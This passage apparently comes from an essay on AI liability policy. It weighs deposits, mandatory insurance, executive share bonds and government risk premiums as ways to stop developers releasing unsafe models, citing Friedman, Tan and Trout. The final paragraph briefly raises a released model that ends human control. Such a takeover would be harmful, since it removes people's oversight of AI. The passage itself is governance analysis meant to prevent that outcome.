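A developer might take more risks if it knew others would pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the developer spend all its own money first. But he thinks it may be better to rescue a company that is close to a breakthrough in safety, and many AI executives could persuade themselves that their company is close to one. He suggests treating such help as a loan.

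### What this changes for the executive

If the executive's $20 million gain from an early release comes through her 2 percent stake, the company gains $1 billion. She would be worse off if the early release were certain to make the company lose a deposit of more than $1 billion. This holds whatever the size of her stake, because the gain and the loss both reach her through the same shares.

An insurance premium has much less effect on her. Suppose an insurer covers the first $20 billion of damage, learns that she has skipped the check, and thinks this adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster. It raises the premium by $200 million, and her share is $4 million. She still skips the check. But if the law requires insurance before release, the insurer can refuse to cover the model until she runs the check. This has the same effect as a regulator refusing a license, and it works even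 on a founder who controls her board.

A deposit won't deter a founder whose reasons aren't financial. Sam Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, so he would personally lose nothing if it forfeited a deposit. A founder who wants to be the first to build AGI might willingly forfeit her shareholders' money to do it. An independent board would presumably object to losing $1 billion, but Musk's shareholders can't outvote him.

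A law could require executives to post some of their own shares, although none of these proposals does. A tenth of Amodei's remaining stake would be worth about $2.9 billion, ten times what he would gain from a one percent rise in the share price. The law would also have to stop the company from replacing any shares an executive lost. It still would not deter someone like Altman, and a billionaire who expected her company to win the race might risk losing her shares anyway.

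### When nobody could collect

An insurer would never pay a claim after human extinction, so it has no financial reason to charge for that risk. Like an executive who fears only prosecution, it would gain nothing from a test that reduces only the chance of extinction. A rival's promise to share the cost is equally worthless in that case, because nobody would be left to collect the money.

Like Tan, Trout expects precautions against lesser catastrophes to reduce this risk too, to the extent that the two are linked. He has proposed elsewhere that the government charge developers a premium for risks that no private insurer could cover, and spend some of the money on safety. The premium would in effect be a tax on dangerous development, and it could influence developers because they would have to pay while the government still existed to collect it.

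Tan's deposit works for the same reason. The developer loses it on the day it releases a model without certification, when the custodian is still there to keep the money. But if the examiners don't know how to test for the risk of extinction, a developer can meet every requirement, keep its deposit and still release a model that ends human control.
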